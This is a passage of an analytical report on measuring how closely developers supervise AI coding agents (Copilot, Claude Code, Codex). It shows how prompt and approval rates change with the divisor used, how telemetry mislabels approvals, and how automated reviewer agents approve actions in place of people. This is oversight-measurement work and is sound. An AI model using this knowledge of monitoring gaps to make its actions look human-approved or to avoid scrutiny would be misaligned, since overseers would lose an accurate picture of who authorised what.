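| Model calls and tool calls together | 1,535.2 million | 6.2 per 100 |
| Tool calls | 774.7 million | 12.3 per 100 |
| Model calls | 760.5 million | 12.5 per 100 |
| File edits | about 149 million | 64 per 100 |
| Terminal commands | about 132 million | 72 per 100 |
| Turns | 95.1 million | 1 per turn |
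| Sessions | 13.5 million | 7.0 per session |
| Users | 3.2 million | 30 per user in the week |
| Hours of agent work, from the mean turn | 396 seconds per turn | 9 per hour |
| Hours of agent work, from the median turn | 63 seconds per turn | 57 per hour |
| Hours elapsed, from the mean session | 62.6 minutes per session | 6 per hour |

The rows for edits and commands are based on the total number of tool calls multiplied by each type's share of calls in the study. Terminal commands are 17.0% of calls and file edits are 19.2%. The file edits come from five tools, which replace a piece of text (9.8%), apply patches (3.0%), create files (2.9%), make several replacements at once (2.2%) and make general edits (1.3%).

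Users prompted once for every eight tool calls but nearly six times for every eight terminal commands. Leaving out each session's opening prompt would lower the rate in every row by 14%, so the ratio between the two rates would not change.

Liu and colleagues report that the agent initiates 87% of model calls. This figure restates the ratio of model calls to user prompts, because a user prompt triggers about one call in eight and the agent's loop triggers the rest. In a median turn of 4.5 model calls, the agent's share would be 78%.

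Dividing the study's totals gives 7.0 turns and 57 tool calls per session, but its published averages are 6.1 and 43.6. With those averages, the rate would be 14 prompts per 100 tool calls instead of 12. The researchers used a subset of the records for everything except aggregate metrics, which may explain the difference. The table uses the totals for all counts, and the published averages and medians for the rows about time.

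The same turns give either 9 or 57 prompts per hour of agent working time. The pooled rate is 9, while 57 is the rate for someone who gives the agent one median turn after another. The rates differ so much because a few turns are very long, which pushes the mean (396 seconds) above the 90th percentile (392 seconds). Slow commands partly explain these long turns. A terminal command or build typically takes a few seconds at most, but the average is 68 seconds for terminal commands and 78 for builds. The higher rate is closer to most people's experience, but it leaves out the long turns in which the agent does most of its unattended work.

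Elapsed time is even less reliable. Dividing the mean number of turns per session (6.1) by the mean session length (62.6 minutes) gives about 6 prompts per hour, while dividing the medians (3 turns and 4.2 minutes) gives about 43. The study also reports a median user pause between turns of 25 minutes, but a median gap of 2.9 minutes between the last model call of one turn and the first of the next. These two intervals should be nearly the same. One median may weight each session equally and the other each gap equally, in which case this difference also comes from weighting.

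### A few long sessions hold much of the activity

When a conversation grows too long for the model, Copilot summarises the earlier part and continues from the summary. Sessions with at least one such summary made up 7.8% of all sessions but 38.9% of tool calls. They averaged about 290 tool calls each, compared with 38 for the other sessions.

According to the published percentiles, the median session had 13 tool calls, and three-quarters of sessions had no more than 46. Even if every session in the lower half had 13 and every session in the next quarter had 46, these three-quarters would contain only about 41% of all tool calls. The longest quarter of sessions must therefore contain at least about 59%, so a pooled ratio per tool call mostly reflects those sessions.

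An invented split shows the consequences. Suppose users sent 15 prompts per 100 tool calls in ordinary sessions and 8 per 100 in sessions with a summary. The pooled rate would be

0.611 × 15 + 0.389 × 8 = 12.3

which matches the real total. If each session counted equally, the average would be 14.5. Now suppose users prompted half as often in the sessions with a summary and just as often in the rest. The pooled rate would fall by 13%, to 10.7, but the average across sessions would fall by only 2%, to 14.1. An analyst who wanted to detect weaker supervision of long sessions would need the pooled figure, and one who wanted to know about most sessions could be misled by it.

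The number of tool calls per turn is also skewed. The median Copilot turn has 4 tool calls, which would give 25 prompts per 100 calls, about twice the pooled rate. In the TraceLab data from Zhu and colleagues, the mean of 10.8 tool calls per request gives about 9 prompts per 100 calls, while the median of 2 gives 50.

### Different units rank users differently

Liu and colleagues sort users into five types by how they use the agent. The study gives the median number of sessions and turns per user over the week, and the median number of tool calls and tokens per turn. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) Dividing one by another gives approximate prompt rates for each type:

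| User type | Share of users | Prompts per session | Prompts per 100 tool calls | Prompts per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers, who mostly read and search code | 41.7% | 3 | 21 | 4.9 |
| Coders, who read, edit and run code | 30.4% | 10 | 16 | 2.4 |
| Terminal users, who mostly run commands | 11.0% | 3.5 | 25 | 4.7 |
| Deep-loop users, who start long agent runs | 9.2% | 3 | 5 | 0.9 |
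| Chat-only users, who never use tools | 7.6% | 2 | undefined | 43 |

These are ratios of medians, so the rates for actual users may differ. The top group still changes across the last three columns, with coders prompting most per session, terminal users per tool call, and chat-only users per token. All five groups have one prompt per turn.

Readers and deep-loop users both send about three prompts per session, but readers send four times as many per tool call. A manager who measured prompts per session would conclude that the two groups supervise their agents about equally. If the same manager measured prompts per tool call, they might decide that the deep-loop users need training.

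A pooled rate can also change because the mix of users changes. At weekends, turns contain more tool calls, so users send fewer prompts per call. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may take on more ambitious tasks when nobody interrupts them, but they also find that deep-loop users are more active at weekends. Even if each person worked the same way all week, the pooled rate would still fall on Saturday because more of the calls would come from deep-loop users.

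### What makes the count of tool calls so large

The largest item is a tool that opens files, which makes up 35.0% of all tool calls. Leaving it out raises the rate from 12.3 to 19 prompts per 100 calls. Tools that search code, list files or symbols, or fetch error messages make up another 17%. Leaving those out as well raises the rate to about 26 per 100, more than double the original.

Parallel calls have only a modest effect on the rate. Copilot's model can request several tools in one batch, and one batch in the data contained 108 calls, but 93% of batches contain a single call and most of the others contain two or three. If the parallel batches averaged three calls, counting each batch as one action would reduce the divisor by about 12% and raise the rate from 12.3 to 14. Most parallel calls only read, so a count of edits or terminal commands would hardly change.

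Retry loops have a much larger effect. In 9.1% of turns, the agent kept trying to recover from repeated failures, such as a build that would not complete. These turns had a median of 36 model calls and 34 batches of tool calls. If the average is close to the median and each batch holds about one call, these turns account for roughly 38% of all tool calls. Users sent only about 3 prompts per 100 tool calls in these turns, and excluding them would raise the overall rate to 18 per 100.

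There is a reasonable argument for excluding retries, since otherwise a more reliable build tool would make people look like closer supervisors. There is also a good argument for keeping them, because an agent that has failed thirty times in a row may well need help, and the low rate in these turns is evidence that it often took many actions without any. Excluding the loops would remove some of the work in which people were least involved.

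Failures also affect the narrower counts. Roughly 73% of terminal commands succeed, and counting only these would raise the rate from 72 prompts per 100 commands to about 99. But a command can fail after it has deleted or changed something, so a count of successful commands would be a poor measure of changes.

Turns without tool calls have the opposite effect and raise the rate. In 20.2% of turns, the model answers directly, for example to explain something or make a plan. The prompts for these turns count in the numerator but add no tool calls to the denominator. Excluding them lowers the rate from 12.3 to 9.8 prompts per 100 calls.

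### How a rising rate can become a falling one

Let H be the number of human acts, and let A and B be two counts of the agent's work. Then

H / A = (H / B) × (B / A)

Changing the divisor from B to A multiplies the rate by B/A. If this factor is the same for two groups or two periods, they compare the same way under both units. If the factor differs, the gap between them can widen, shrink or reverse.

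Interruptions in Claude Code are a good test. Anthropic found that newer users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, an increase of 1.8 times. Let p be the share of turns that users interrupt and k the average number of tool calls per turn. With at most one interruption in a turn,

interruptions per tool call = p / k

This rate rises with experience if k grows by a factor of less than 1.8, and falls if k grows by more. Anthropic doesn't report k by how long people have used the product, so any growth in k is an assumption. The table starts from 10 tool calls per turn for newer users.

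| Assumed growth in k | Tool calls per turn | Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 → 10 | 5.0 → 9.0 |
| 1.4 times | 10 → 14 | 5.0 → 6.4 |
| 1.8 times | 10 → 18 | 5.0 → 5.0 |
| 2.4 times | 10 → 24 | 5.0 → 3.8 |

Two of these assumptions come from Anthropic's later study of expertise, in which expert sessions had 2.4 times as many actions per prompt as novice sessions. On that basis, experienced users would interrupt less per tool call, and the finding would reverse.

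The study also adjusted for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model. Actions per prompt then rose by 9% with each step up a five-point scale of expertise, which compounds to about 1.4 times (1.09⁴) over the four steps from novice to expert. If actions per prompt grew by that much, experienced users would still interrupt more per tool call, but the increase would be 28% instead of 80%.

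Neither figure is conclusive, because the study rates how well someone understands the task at hand, not how long they have used Claude Code. But the two figures fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the reversal is a realistic possibility. The unadjusted growth is the better choice for measuring how much of the agent's activity goes uninterrupted in practice, since harder tasks are part of what experienced people do. Testing whether experience itself changes how people supervise requires the adjusted growth.

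The same threshold applies to other units. Experienced users would interrupt less per hour of agent work if their turns lasted more than 1.8 times as long, and less per file edit if their turns contained more than 1.8 times as many edits.

Interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, a drop of 39%. This result is harder to reverse by changing the unit. Interventions per tool call would have risen only if the number of tool calls per session fell by more than 39%. If that number grew, interventions per call would have fallen even faster than interventions per session.

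How m changed between August and December 2025 is again an assumption, but there are data for the preceding months. Anthropic compared 200,000 of its staff's Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. The average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The longest run of tool calls without human input rose from an average of 9.8 calls to 21.2. Suppose both changes continued at the same monthly pace from August to December, and that ordinary runs grew as fast as the longest ones. The fall in interventions would then be:

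| Divisor | Change in interventions |
|---|---|
| Session | −39% |
| Turn | −19% |
| Tool call | −52% |

The rate falls in all three rows, by about a fifth to about a half. The last row is the most speculative, because the longest run in a transcript can double while the average run stays the same.

### Conclusions that hold for every unit

The ratio between the rates of two human acts in the same data doesn't depend on the unit, because the divisor cancels. Baumann and colleagues found a tenfold gap between pushback and interruptions per turn, and the gap would be just as large per tool call, per commit or per hour. A different definition of pushback could change it.

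Some comparisons between groups also hold. Copilot's coders send more prompts than its deep-loop users per session, per tool call and per token, and the two groups tie only per turn, where a tie is unavoidable. It is therefore fairly safe to say that coders direct their agents more closely than deep-loop users do. Coders and terminal users can't be ranked this way, because which group sends more prompts depends on the unit.

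Copilot's agent also acts more often than its users prompt it, whether an action means a model call, a tool call, an edit or a terminal command. This is little evidence of whether the supervision is adequate. A ratio such as one human act for every eight agent actions holds only for the unit used to count the agent's actions. The finding that experienced users interrupt more often is well supported when interruptions are measured per turn, but it is uncertain when they are measured per tool call.

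Datasets can also have similar prompt rates by one unit and different rates by another, so similar rates per tool call may not reflect a stable feature of coding agents. Users sent about 12 prompts per 100 tool calls in the Copilot data, 11 in SWE-chat and 9 in TraceLab. The rates per 100 file edits were also close, at 64 for Copilot and 70 for SWE-chat. But per 100 terminal commands, users sent 72 prompts in Copilot and 25 in SWE-chat.

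## Why the same count means different things in different products

Copilot has 72 prompts per 100 terminal commands and SWE-chat has 25, a gap that may come largely from differences in the agents' tools. Terminal commands make up 17% of tool calls in Copilot, because it has separate tools for opening files, searching code and fetching errors. They make up 46% in SWE-chat. An agent that does more of its work through the terminal runs more commands per prompt, even if its user supervises it just as closely.

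TraceLab allows a more direct comparison because it puts sessions from two products, Claude Code and Codex, into one format.

### How TraceLab combines the two products

Zhu and colleagues built TraceLab for engineers who design the systems that run language models on servers, so oversight wasn't their subject. Its sessions come from their group's own research and development work at the University of Washington.

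By default, both products save a log of every session on the user's computer. One program converts these logs into a table with one row per step. Another program replaces the identifiers of users, projects and sessions with pseudonyms and deletes the text of prompts, tool inputs and tool results, keeping only its length.

Of the 43 developers in the June 2026 release, 37 used Claude Code and 22 used Codex, so 16 used both.

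Actions in a shared format can still differ between products. Zhu and colleagues observed 54 different tools in Claude Code and 31 in Codex. Over 80% of Claude Code's calls go to its top three tools, which run shell commands, read files and edit files. Codex's top three account for 95% of its calls. They run commands (`exec_command`), communicate with a running command (`write_stdin`) and edit files (`apply_patch`). That leaves at most 5% of Codex's calls for a separate file-reading tool, so it must do most of its reading through the shell.

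### Prompts per tool call in Claude Code and Codex

TraceLab doesn't keep approvals, so prompts are the only human acts we can compare. For the June release, the closest available count of prompts in each product is the number of steps that a user message started. The published figures, 16,927 for Claude Code and 17,033 for Codex, leave out the first step of each session. Adding one step per session gives about 19,600 for Claude Code and 18,600 for Codex. The sum of these estimates is within 1% of the total implied by the published average of 8.9 such steps per session.

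The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, gives the number of requests (turns) by product for a larger version of the data that runs to 24 July 2026.

| | Claude Code, June | Codex, June | Claude Code, July | Codex, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 2,676 | 1,589 | 5,319 | 2,739 |
| Tool calls | 142,388 | 290,122 | 305,005 | 438,814 |
| Prompts | about 19,600 | about 18,600 | 47,675 | 36,863 |
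| Prompts per 100 tool calls | 14 | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| Prompts per 100 steps | 14 | 9 | 16 | 10 |
| Prompts per session | 7.3 | 11.7 | 9.0 | 13.5 |

In the June data, Claude Code users prompted 2.1 times as often as Codex users per tool call, but Codex users prompted 1.6 times as often per session. The results differ because Codex sessions averaged 183 tool calls, compared with 53 in Claude Code. Depending on the measure, someone could use the same sessions to argue that either product's users direct their agent more closely.

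In the July data, Codex users also sent more prompts for each hour the model spent generating text, about 60 compared with about 37 for Claude Code users. Including the time that tools ran would make the comparison less reliable, because Claude Code's tool times can include waits for the user's approval.

### Calls that mostly wait

Part of the gap per tool call comes from how Codex handles slow commands. It moves them into the background, and the model then calls `write_stdin` to wait for a command to finish, send it text or stop it.

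The June data include both a total duration and a running time for about 253,000 Codex calls, which took 418 hours in all. About 61,000 of these, or 24%, are `write_stdin` calls. They took 315 of the 418 hours, an average of about 19 seconds each.

A developer might approve a two-minute build once. If Claude Code runs the build in a single call, there is one approval for one call. If Codex starts it and then waits for it to finish in calls of average length, there is one approval for about seven calls, even though the developer made the same decision.

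Leaving the waiting calls out of the call count narrows the gap between the products. If `write_stdin` makes up the same share of all Codex calls as of the timed ones, the June Codex rate rises from 6.4 to 8.5 prompts per 100 calls, and the gap shrinks from a factor of 2.1 to about 1.6. If none of the untimed calls are `write_stdin`, the gap is a factor of about 1.7. For the July data, SyFI TraceLab counts 76,000 waiting calls, and removing them reduces the gap from a factor of 1.9 to 1.5.

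This correction goes slightly too far, since some `write_stdin` calls do more than wait. An agent may use one to respond to an installer's prompt, which could change the system as much as a new command would. It may also use one to send Ctrl+C, the usual signal to stop a command. An analyst shouldn't count this as a human interruption, because the agent is stopping its own command.

Removing file reads widens the gap again. In the July data, 64,000 Claude Code calls use its file-reading tool, and leaving them out raises Claude Code's rate from 16 to 20 prompts per 100 calls. An analyst who sorts calls by tool name can't remove Codex's file reads, because a shell command that reads a file has the same tool name as one that deletes it. With both corrections, Claude Code's rate is about 1.95 times Codex's, slightly more than before either correction, although no user's behaviour has changed.

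File edits are even harder to compare. The June timing data include only 2,500 `apply_patch` calls because they leave out calls without both durations, and most patches are probably among the calls left out. Codex's top three tools account for about 276,000 calls, and the other two have at least 245,000, so there could be up to about 31,000 patches. The rate would be about 745 prompts per 100 patches with the timed calls alone and 60 with the higher count, a more than twelvefold difference due only to the missing calls.

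Tools also change over time. In the July data, `exec` has replaced `apply_patch` as one of Codex's three most common tools, with 47,000 calls. A list of tools to exclude can therefore go out of date within weeks.

### Different people, tasks and models

The remaining gap of about 1.6 times could come from differences between the developers rather than the products. Of the 43 developers, 21 used only Claude Code and 6 used only Codex. If those six tended to write long, detailed prompts and leave the agent alone, that would lower Codex's rate. The data include a stable pseudonym for each person, so an analyst could compare the two products among the 16 developers who used both. This would remove differences between people, but the sample would be small.

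The 16 may also have used the products for different work. Someone who asks Claude Code quick questions and leaves Codex to run long experiments would send more prompts per tool call in Claude Code. The released data can't rule this out because they omit the text that would show what each task was.

Models are a third possible cause, because a model that checks its work more often would make more calls per prompt in any product. Opus 4.7 made up 63% of Claude Code's use in June, and GPT-5.5 made up 48% of Codex's. Each product ran only its own company's models, so these data don't show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the product.

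Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the data reflect their own projects and habits. The comparison is useful mainly for testing the method, because changing the divisor reverses the ranking of the two products even within one research group.

### What the missing approvals could add

SyFI TraceLab's timing data put a rough limit on how often Codex users approved commands. For each timed call, TraceLab subtracts the tool's running time from the total time between the request and the result. The difference includes any wait for approval, along with delays from starting the shell and scheduling the work.

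In the July data, this difference was at most 0.38 seconds for 90% of the 248,000 timed `exec_command` calls. Nobody can read and answer a permission request that quickly, so at most about 25,000 of these commands waited for a person.

Codex users made about 37,000 requests in the same data, so including approvals, at that limit, could add up to two-thirds to the number of human acts. The true number of approvals may be far smaller, because slow start-up also produces long gaps. Claude Code has no matching running times, so even this rough limit can't be calculated for it.

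### What each product records

A company that uses both products can collect more than TraceLab contains. Besides the local logs, both can send records of their activity to a server that the company chooses. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the records for Claude Code, and OpenAI's configuration guide lists those for Codex. The main ones for measuring oversight are:

| Subject | Claude Code | Codex |
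|---|---|---|
| Prompts | `user_prompt`: a prompt and its length | `codex.user_prompt`: a prompt and its length |
| Decisions on tool calls | `tool_decision`: accept or reject, with the source of the decision | `codex.tool_decision`: approved or denied, with the source of the decision |
| Results of permission requests | The source in `tool_decision` shows how the user answered | `approval.requested`: approved, approved with amendment, approved for session, denied or abort |
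| Edits | `code_edit_tool.decision`: accepted and rejected edits | `tool.call`: calls to each tool, including `apply_patch` |
| Sessions | `session.count`: each start of a session | `thread.started`: each new thread |
| Finished or discarded work | `commit.count` and `pull_request.count` | `task.undo`: each time someone or something triggers an undo |
| Time | `active_time.total`: active seconds, divided between user and product | `turn.e2e_duration_ms`: length of a full turn |

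Some of these rows are less alike than they look. Claude Code's session counter increases not only when a user starts a session but also when they resume an old one, even though the session keeps its identifier. If a developer sends 12 prompts in total in a session that they resume on two later days, the counter records three sessions, which gives an average of 4 prompts per session. Counting by identifier gives 12. Opening Claude Code's dashboard of agents also increases the counter, but that increase has a label that lets an analyst exclude it.

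Anthropic describes the counter for edit decisions as increasing when the user accepts or rejects an edit, but these decisions can also come from settings or scripts. The total number of accepted edits may therefore include many that no person saw.

Claude Code counts the commits and pull requests it creates. OpenAI's catalogue has no such counters for Codex, so a company would have to look for Codex's commits in its Git history. Codex does count undo actions, which none of Claude Code's eight main counters covers. Undo counts could be useful evidence of oversight because an undo often means that someone looked at the work and didn't want it.

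Claude Code's active time comes closest to a measure of human attention. It excludes idle periods and separates the user's keyboard activity from the time the product spends working. However, a developer who reads carefully without touching the keyboard could have little recorded time. Codex's turn duration covers the full turn, which may include waits for the user's approval. OpenAI lists no field that separates those waits from the agent's work.

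The two companies also differ in which records they receive and which their customers can see. OpenAI lists `approval.requested` among the anonymous usage data that Codex sends to OpenAI by default. The logs that a customer can export include `codex.tool_decision`, for which OpenAI documents only two outcomes, approved and denied. A customer may therefore see that a user approved a command but not whether the approval covered one command or the whole session.

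Even similar words can describe different acts. In Claude Code, `user_abort` usually means that the user dismissed a permission request without answering it. In a programming kit for Codex (docs.rs, *permissions.rs*), "abort" means stopping the session until the user's next command. That is closer to an interruption than to a refusal, so counting aborts as refusals in both products would mix dismissed requests with orders to stop work.

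### One approval in two logs

In the invented test-fixing session, the developer's approval of the first edit also covered the three later ones. An interactive Claude Code log correctly shows one human approval for the four edits, with the source `user_temporary`.

A company can also run Claude Code inside its own software, through Anthropic's Agent SDK. According to Anthropic, the log then records `user_temporary` as the source of both the original choice and every later call it covers. All four edits appear to have human approval, although the developer still clicked only once.

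Saved rules have the same effect. The developer's settings allowed the four runs of the failing test. If that rule came from an earlier choice of "don't ask again", the interactive log records the source of the four runs as `config`, while the SDK log records it as `user_permanent`. Once the approvals for the full test run and the commit are included, the SDK log would contain ten approvals with a user as their source, and the interactive log would contain three.

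Codex would probably have asked less often. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex normally works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and whether it can use the network. For a folder under version control, the recommended setting lets Codex edit files and run commands inside the project without asking, but it asks when it needs to go outside these limits. The first edit and the full test run would go ahead without a request. The commit might need one, because the sandbox protects the folder where Git stores its data.

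The next table assumes the same 20 tool calls and two prompts in every case, and one request for the commit in Codex.

| How the session runs | Approvals with a user as their source | Prompts and approvals | Human acts per tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, interactive, manual mode | 3 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Claude Code, through the SDK | 10 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Codex, recommended setting | 1 | 3 | 0.15 |
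| Codex, with a second agent reviewing requests | 0 | 2 | 0.10 |

The highest rate is six times the lowest. The first two rows differ only because of labelling. In the two Codex rows, the developer did make fewer decisions than in the first row, but this was because of the settings, and the developer may have paid just as much attention to the work.

These settings also affect what an approval rate means. In Claude Code's manual mode, a request may be for any ordinary edit or test run. In Codex, it is usually for something the sandbox doesn't allow. If users refused 3% of requests in Claude Code and 10% in Codex, the Codex users might be stricter, or they might just be seeing riskier requests. The comparison also depends on the date, because auto mode became Claude Code's default in August 2026.

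A session-long approval can also cover different things in the two products. In interactive Claude Code, the hypothetical developer's one session approval covered every later edit. OpenAI describes a design for Codex that stores session approvals for edits by file path. Suppose Codex is in read-only mode, where edits need permission, and makes ten edits across four files, each edit changing one file. A user who approves each file for the session would answer four requests. If one patch changed all four files, a single approval could cover them.

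According to OpenAI (2026), a user can approve a single command or approve that type of action for the session. The number of approvals then depends on how broadly the product defines a type. A narrow definition produces more clicks and makes the user look more involved, even if the user still spends only half a second thinking about each one.

Labels can also change when a company updates a product. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded some failed permission requests as `user_reject`, for example when the software answering the request returned an invalid response. It now records them as `config`. An organisation with many such failures would see its recorded human refusals fall after the update, even if its users did nothing differently.

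### When another agent gives the approval

In both products, a model can answer some permission requests in place of the person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how this works in Codex. When the main agent proposes an action that needs approval, a separate reviewer agent sees the proposed action and a shortened record of the session. The reviewer allows or refuses the action and explains why. Routine actions inside the sandbox still go ahead without this review.

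A change to Codex's code on 19 March 2026 gave approvals by an automated reviewer their own label. According to OpenAI's *codex-otel* (2026), Codex logs these approvals with the source `automated_reviewer`, while direct human approvals keep the source `user`. OpenAI's configuration guide still listed only configuration and user as sources, so an analyst who relied on it could overlook the automated reviewer.

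The labels for approved calls in interactive sessions now compare roughly as follows:

| Who or what approved the call | Source in Claude Code | Source in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| A person answering a request | `user_temporary` or `user_permanent` | `user` |
| A saved setting | `config` | `config` |
| A reviewing model | Probably `config` | `automated_reviewer` |

The entry for Claude Code's reviewing model is an inference, because Anthropic's list of sources has no separate label for it. The `config` label covers decisions based on the active permission mode, which would include auto mode. If this is right, an analyst can separate human decisions from other decisions in both products, but can separate a model's review from a fixed rule only in Codex. An analyst could then measure coverage that includes automated review for Codex, but would mostly have to guess it for Claude Code.

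The `approval.requested` counter doesn't solve this, because the fields OpenAI lists for it include the tool and the outcome but not who or what made the decision. If the reviewing agent made 90 of 100 approvals, the counter alone wouldn't show that a person made only 10.

Humans can also step in after the automated decision. If the automated reviewer refuses an action, a Codex user can open a list of recent refusals and approve one for a single retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can refuse again. The approval is an act of oversight, but it may not lead to any agent action. In that case, a rate of human decisions per completed tool call would count the approval in the numerator with no matching action in the denominator.

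The products also respond differently to repeated refusals. Codex automatically interrupts the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in a turn. Claude Code's auto mode starts asking the user for permission again after three blocked actions in a row. Someone comparing interruptions per turn could therefore mistake the Codex interruption for a human stopping the agent.

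## Ways to make figures comparable

Part of the gap between products exists only because they label the same events differently. In the invented test-fixing session, the same three approvals count as three in an interactive Claude Code log and as ten when Claude Code runs through the SDK. If every product logged the same events under the same definitions, this part of the gap would disappear.

### A shared log format

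OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the records programs keep of their own activity, has been drafting definitions for generative AI. Its basic record is the span, which covers one operation from start to finish. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, each invocation of an agent produces an `invoke_agent` span, which can include the agent's name and version and a conversation identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds an `execute_tool` span for each tool execution, with the tool's name and, where available, an identifier for the call.

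The definition of an agent run doesn't specify where one run ends and the next begins. A product could treat either each turn or the whole session as one invocation. The invented session would then contain two runs or one, so the developer's five acts would average 2.5 or 5 per run. A subagent is also an agent, so starting one could add a run without any human message.

A tool execution is nearly the same as a tool call, except that a call the user refuses never executes. If an analyst divides refusals by executions, each refusal adds one to the numerator and removes one from the denominator. If users refuse 20 of 100 requested calls, the rate is 0.20 refusals per requested call but 0.25 per executed call.

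Separating reads from changes would still be difficult. OpenTelemetry's tool types (function, extension and datastore) describe where a tool runs or what it connects to, not whether it changes anything. A call's arguments would often show whether it makes a change, but products record them only if someone turns that option on, and OpenTelemetry warns that they may contain sensitive information.

The definitions are also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that their status is "Development" and that OpenTelemetry moved them in June 2026 to a separate repository, which had no official release by 21 August. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.41 added a span for workflows and split the agent span into two kinds, one mainly for remote agents and one for agents inside the calling program. OpenTelemetry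 also tells developers whose software uses version 1.36 or earlier not to change the default version. Two products can therefore follow the conventions and still produce different records.

The most serious gap for measuring oversight is human approval. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, points out that the conventions have no field for a person's decision and no way to link an approval to the action it allowed. It argues that they suit developers looking for bugs better than auditors who need to know who authorised what. Companies can add their own fields, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but then labels again differ between companies.

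A useful approval record would identify the call, who or what made the decision, which later calls the decision covers, and when the request and the answer were made. The tool span already has a field for the call's identifier, so OpenTelemetry could add the rest without changing what counts as a tool execution.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a signed record that links a commit to all the agent sessions behind it. This would help with the matching problem in SWE-chat, where fewer than half of the sessions had an unambiguous link to committed lines. The record must name an accountable owner and can also name reviewers, but a reviewer's name doesn't show which of the agent's actions that person approved. In the paper's example, the owner and the reviewer are the same person. The signature lets an auditor detect later edits, but it doesn't prove that the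 record is complete or true. Kainan and Hershman, whose employer, JFrog, sells tools for managing software releases, describe the design but don't report any use of it.

Even a complete common format would not remove differences in how the agents work. In the format Zhu and colleagues use, a slow build could still be recorded as one tool call in Claude Code and about seven in Codex.

### Adjusting for the mix of tasks

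Figures for two products may also differ because people use them for different work. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they compare death rates. A town of retired people has a higher death rate than a town of students, even if people of the same age are equally healthy in both. Epidemiologists remove the effect of age through direct standardisation, in which they calculate a death rate for each age group in each town and apply both sets of rates to the same standard population.

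For agents, task complexity can take the place of age. Anthropic found human involvement in 87% of its API's tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Suppose products A and B are used only for these two kinds of task, and users of both behave exactly as those figures describe. If w is the share of tool calls that come from simple tasks, then

coverage = w × 87% + (1 − w) × 67%

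| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls from simple tasks | 80% | 20% |
| Coverage as measured | 83% | 71% |
| Coverage if half the calls came from simple tasks | 77% | 77% |
| Coverage if 30% of the calls came from simple tasks | 73% | 73% |

The 12-point gap disappears under any shared task mix, because it came entirely from differences in tasks. The adjusted figures still depend on which mix is used, so they mean little unless the analyst states the mix.

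The choice of task mix can determine which product ranks higher when users differ in which tasks they supervise. Suppose product C has 90% coverage on simple tasks and 60% on complex ones, while D has 80% and 70%. C leads by 84% to 78% if 80% of calls come from simple tasks, but D leads by 72% to 66% if only 20% do. A single adjusted figure would hide this, so analysts should also publish the coverage for each kind of task.

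The weights in these examples are shares of tool calls, which can differ greatly from shares of tasks. If complex tasks took ten times as many calls as simple ones, a product whose tasks were 80% simple would make only 29% of its calls on simple tasks. Its coverage would be 73%, rather than the 83% obtained by using task shares as weights.

Adjustment also needs accurate labels. Suppose a classifier mislabels the complexity of one call in five, about as often as the SWE-chat classifier disagreed with human labels on pushback. Half of the calls it labels complex in product A would then come from simple tasks. On the half-and-half mix, adjusted coverage would be 81.4% for A and 72.6% for B, so the adjustment would remove only about 3 points of the 12-point gap. With an error rate of one in twenty, a gap of about 3 points would remain even though the two products' users behave identically.

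### Giving comparable users the same tasks

An experiment can control for differences that nobody has measured. Researchers would choose a set of tasks, recruit developers and randomly assign which tasks each developer does in each product. Each developer would use every product, in random order, so that differences in skill or caution affected the figures for all the products about equally.

The large studies of Claude Code, Codex and Copilot don't do this, because the people in them were doing their own work. Two recent experiments, Anthropic's test with a dangerous command and Yan's trial with a simulated day of agent actions, controlled the decisions that participants faced. Both are good evidence on how people supervise an agent, but neither compares products.

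Benchmarks such as SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench give every agent the same programming problems, but no developer supervises the work. Zhu and colleagues add that each problem resembles a single request, so benchmarks miss what builds up over a long session. Some benchmarks also restrict the tools. SWE-bench, for example, has a setting that allows only shell commands, which would remove one of the main differences between Claude Code and Codex.

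Benchmarks could still show how many tool calls each product makes for the same work. If one product averages 20 calls per task and another averages 40, equally attentive users would have half the oversight rate per call with the second. An analyst could double the second product's rate before comparing the two, provided the ratio also held in ordinary use.

A study with users would not have to be very large. Suppose users interrupt 5% of turns in one product and 9% in another, the same difference Anthropic found between newer and experienced users. Researchers would need about 630 turns per product to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. At four turns per session, that is about 160 sessions per product, or 40 developers doing four tasks in each. The number needed would be higher, because turns by the same person tend to be alike.

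Permission settings are a harder problem. If the researchers keep each product's defaults, they test the products as most people use them, but a product that rarely asks for permission will record few approvals. Matching the settings would isolate the users' behaviour, but an exact match may be impossible because Codex relies on a sandbox and Claude Code on a different system of checks. The results could also go out of date quickly, as they would have after the change to auto mode in August 2026. Developers have less to lose when working on a researcher's code than on their own.

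### Publishing several divisors and the raw counts

Companies could publish the counts behind their figures so that readers can choose the divisor. A useful table would list prompts, approvals, refusals and interruptions separately, along with tool calls, file edits, turns, sessions and hours of agent work. Even one extra count, such as tool calls per turn for newer and experienced Claude Code users, could show whether a finding holds under another divisor.

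With only totals, a reader can calculate pooled ratios but not an average or median across sessions. Those require the counts for each session, which are more sensitive because a colleague might recognise someone from the time of a session and an unusually large number of tool calls, even without a name. Removing the text from TraceLab protected its developers, but it also prevents outsiders from sorting the sessions by task complexity and adjusting for it.

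Companies can publish figures for groups instead, but they have to leave out small groups, as Anthropic did, because these create the same problem. Detailed breakdowns quickly produce small groups. If 1,000 customers were spread evenly over 10 industries, 5 levels of complexity and 4 levels of experience, each group would contain only 5 customers. The omitted groups may include the rare and risky uses that a regulator would most want to see.

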